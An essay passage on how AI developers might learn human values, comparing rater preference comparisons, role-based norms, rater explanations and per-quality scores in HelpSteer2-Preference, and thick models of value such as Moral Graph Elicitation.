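Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align an AI system with norms that suit its social role, much as we expect different things of a doctor and a tour guide. They think RLHF already does something like this, though it isn't described that way, because most raters judge whether a response is a good example of its kind.

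For a general-purpose chatbot, the relevant role is that of a good assistant. Such an assistant wouldn't assume it knew what a user wanted. It would help the user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and would sometimes put the user's values ahead of a passing request. It would refuse to harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer a complete list of norms, because they think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate them.

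Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy having it, most may say yes, and the developer will have learned something true about what they enjoy. But the users might answer differently if asked to consider the law and the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, which counting users' preferences would not give them.

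The case for using preferences is still strong, however. A developer can observe what people pick, but has to infer their values using a theory that may be wrong. Comparisons also let people judge for themselves. Tom doesn't have to justify his taste for short answers to a philosopher or a company, and a company that overrides it in the name of his deeper values may be imposing its own. Somebody also still has to choose the norms. If the people affected negotiate them, they will presumably have to vote or bargain, so the result will depend on their preferences about norms. Wang, the philosopher who wrote about hard choices, adds that preference data are abundant, and that the alternatives rely more on experts and so tend to be less democratic.

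I think this defence is a good reason to keep asking people what they prefer, but it is too generous about ordinary rating tasks. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to prioritise following the user's instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, and to choose the shorter answer only if the two tied on everything else. Under these rules Tom should pick the long, honest answer about the washing machine, whichever answer he prefers. The company has already decided how to trade off honesty against brevity, so his label shows only that he can apply that decision.

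Wang also objects that norms for a role can conflict just as values do. A good assistant should be both candid and kind, but the candid reply to a novelist who has just received a tenth rejection may differ from the kind one. If the two replies are incommensurable, the norms don't determine which one the chatbot should give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that a good assistant recognises a hard choice and leaves it to the user, for example by asking the novelist which kind of reply would help. This works for advice but not for a system that has to act at once. As Wang notes, a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to the driver would be dangerous. But this is not a reason to use preferences instead of norms, because people facing a hard choice may have no preference for the system to follow.

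### Asking raters for their reasons

A more direct way to learn why raters picked a response is to ask them. For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters explained each choice in their own words, usually in about four sentences. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the explanations by topic. The model classified 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness and 23.6% length. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mentioned whether a response agreed with the user or matched the user's way of writing.

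Earlier research had found that style and agreement with the user considerably influence people's judgements. Wang and colleagues interpret their low figures as a sign that raters followed the guidance to focus on substance. That may be right, but raters who liked a response because it flattered the user would be unlikely to say so, and some wouldn't have noticed. The explanations also closely match the qualities the guidelines told raters to consider. The figures therefore show which reasons raters thought they should give, and are weaker evidence of what influenced them.

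The explanations didn't help to predict choices either. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write an explanation before naming the better response, and another to name it straight away. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the model that wrote explanations scored 88.1 and the other scored 90.0. They suspect that a model can learn why one response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating what people write. They caution that the dataset was small, with about 6,600 tasks, and that raters had little guidance on how to write their explanations. The result doesn't show that the raters' explanations were false, since a model can also make mistakes when it writes a four-sentence explanation of its own.

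### Rating each quality separately

The same raters scored every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Scores like these would show a developer that the short answer about the washing machine is inaccurate as well as brief, which a single label wouldn't show. To learn how much Tom cares about accuracy and brevity, the developer would still have to compare the scores with his overall choices, including choices where the two qualities conflict.

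Scoring each quality separately did little to improve accuracy. A reward model trained on all five qualities scored 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. But RewardBench checks only whether a model picks the better response, so its scores don't measure how well the model identifies why that response is better.

Ratings and comparisons seem to contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Either something besides helpfulness mattered to them, or a five-point scale was too coarse to record the difference. Wang and colleagues trained a model on helpfulness ratings first and then on comparisons, and it scored 93.7. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. These gaps are small, but they suggest that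 developers gain something by collecting both.

### Giving values a structure

Edelman and colleagues want to replace preferences with what they call thick models of value. They argue that a preference can reflect an impulse, an addiction or social pressure as easily as a value, and that a ranking doesn't show which. Writing values down in plain language doesn't solve the problem, because the words can be ambiguous. If a company tells its chatbot to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "helpful" could mean providing them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them.

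A thick model would restrict what counts as a value and record how values support one another, such as when someone cares about honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants say what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. A pairwise comparison might ask only whether the chatbot should recommend having the baby, and an open question might produce slogans such as "pro-life". In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well.

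It is encouraging that people from a divided public can accept a description of their values, but this doesn't show that the description is accurate or that it predicts what they would choose. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what users think from what the system suggested and they accepted. The same could happen in these interviews. They also acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations.

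The restrictions may be controversial too. Edelman and colleagues describe one approach in which "acquiring wealth" doesn't count as a value because it is only a means to something else. Many people would agree, but a self-made millionaire who is proud of the money itself might reasonably question whose judgement that rule reflects.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Wu's participants readily defended responses they hadn't chosen, so a sincere explanation isn't always a true account of what caused a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some psychologists doubt whether reasons typically cause people's actions. They reply that reasons can still justify actions, which is enough if the aim is to build AI systems that act on justified grounds.

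The reply fits Watson's account of values well. If values are the principles people would defend when calm, Nadia's explanation can be good evidence that she values honesty, even if she picked A for some other reason. However, her explanation would not reliably predict what she will pick next time.

A developer can check explanations against further choices. If Nadia says she picked the answer about the car for its honesty, she should also tend to pick honest answers when they are long. The developer can use her explanation to choose a pair that tests it, such as one where the honest answer is long. Neither the labels nor the explanations from HelpSteer2-Preference are enough for this check on their own.

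Suppose Tom also says that honesty matters most to him, but he picks the short, invented answer in eight pairs out of ten. His choices are better evidence of what motivates him. His claim may still be true of his values if he thinks he ought to be more patient, or he may only be repeating the company's guidelines. The developer could find out more by asking him about answers to his own questions, with no guidelines to follow.
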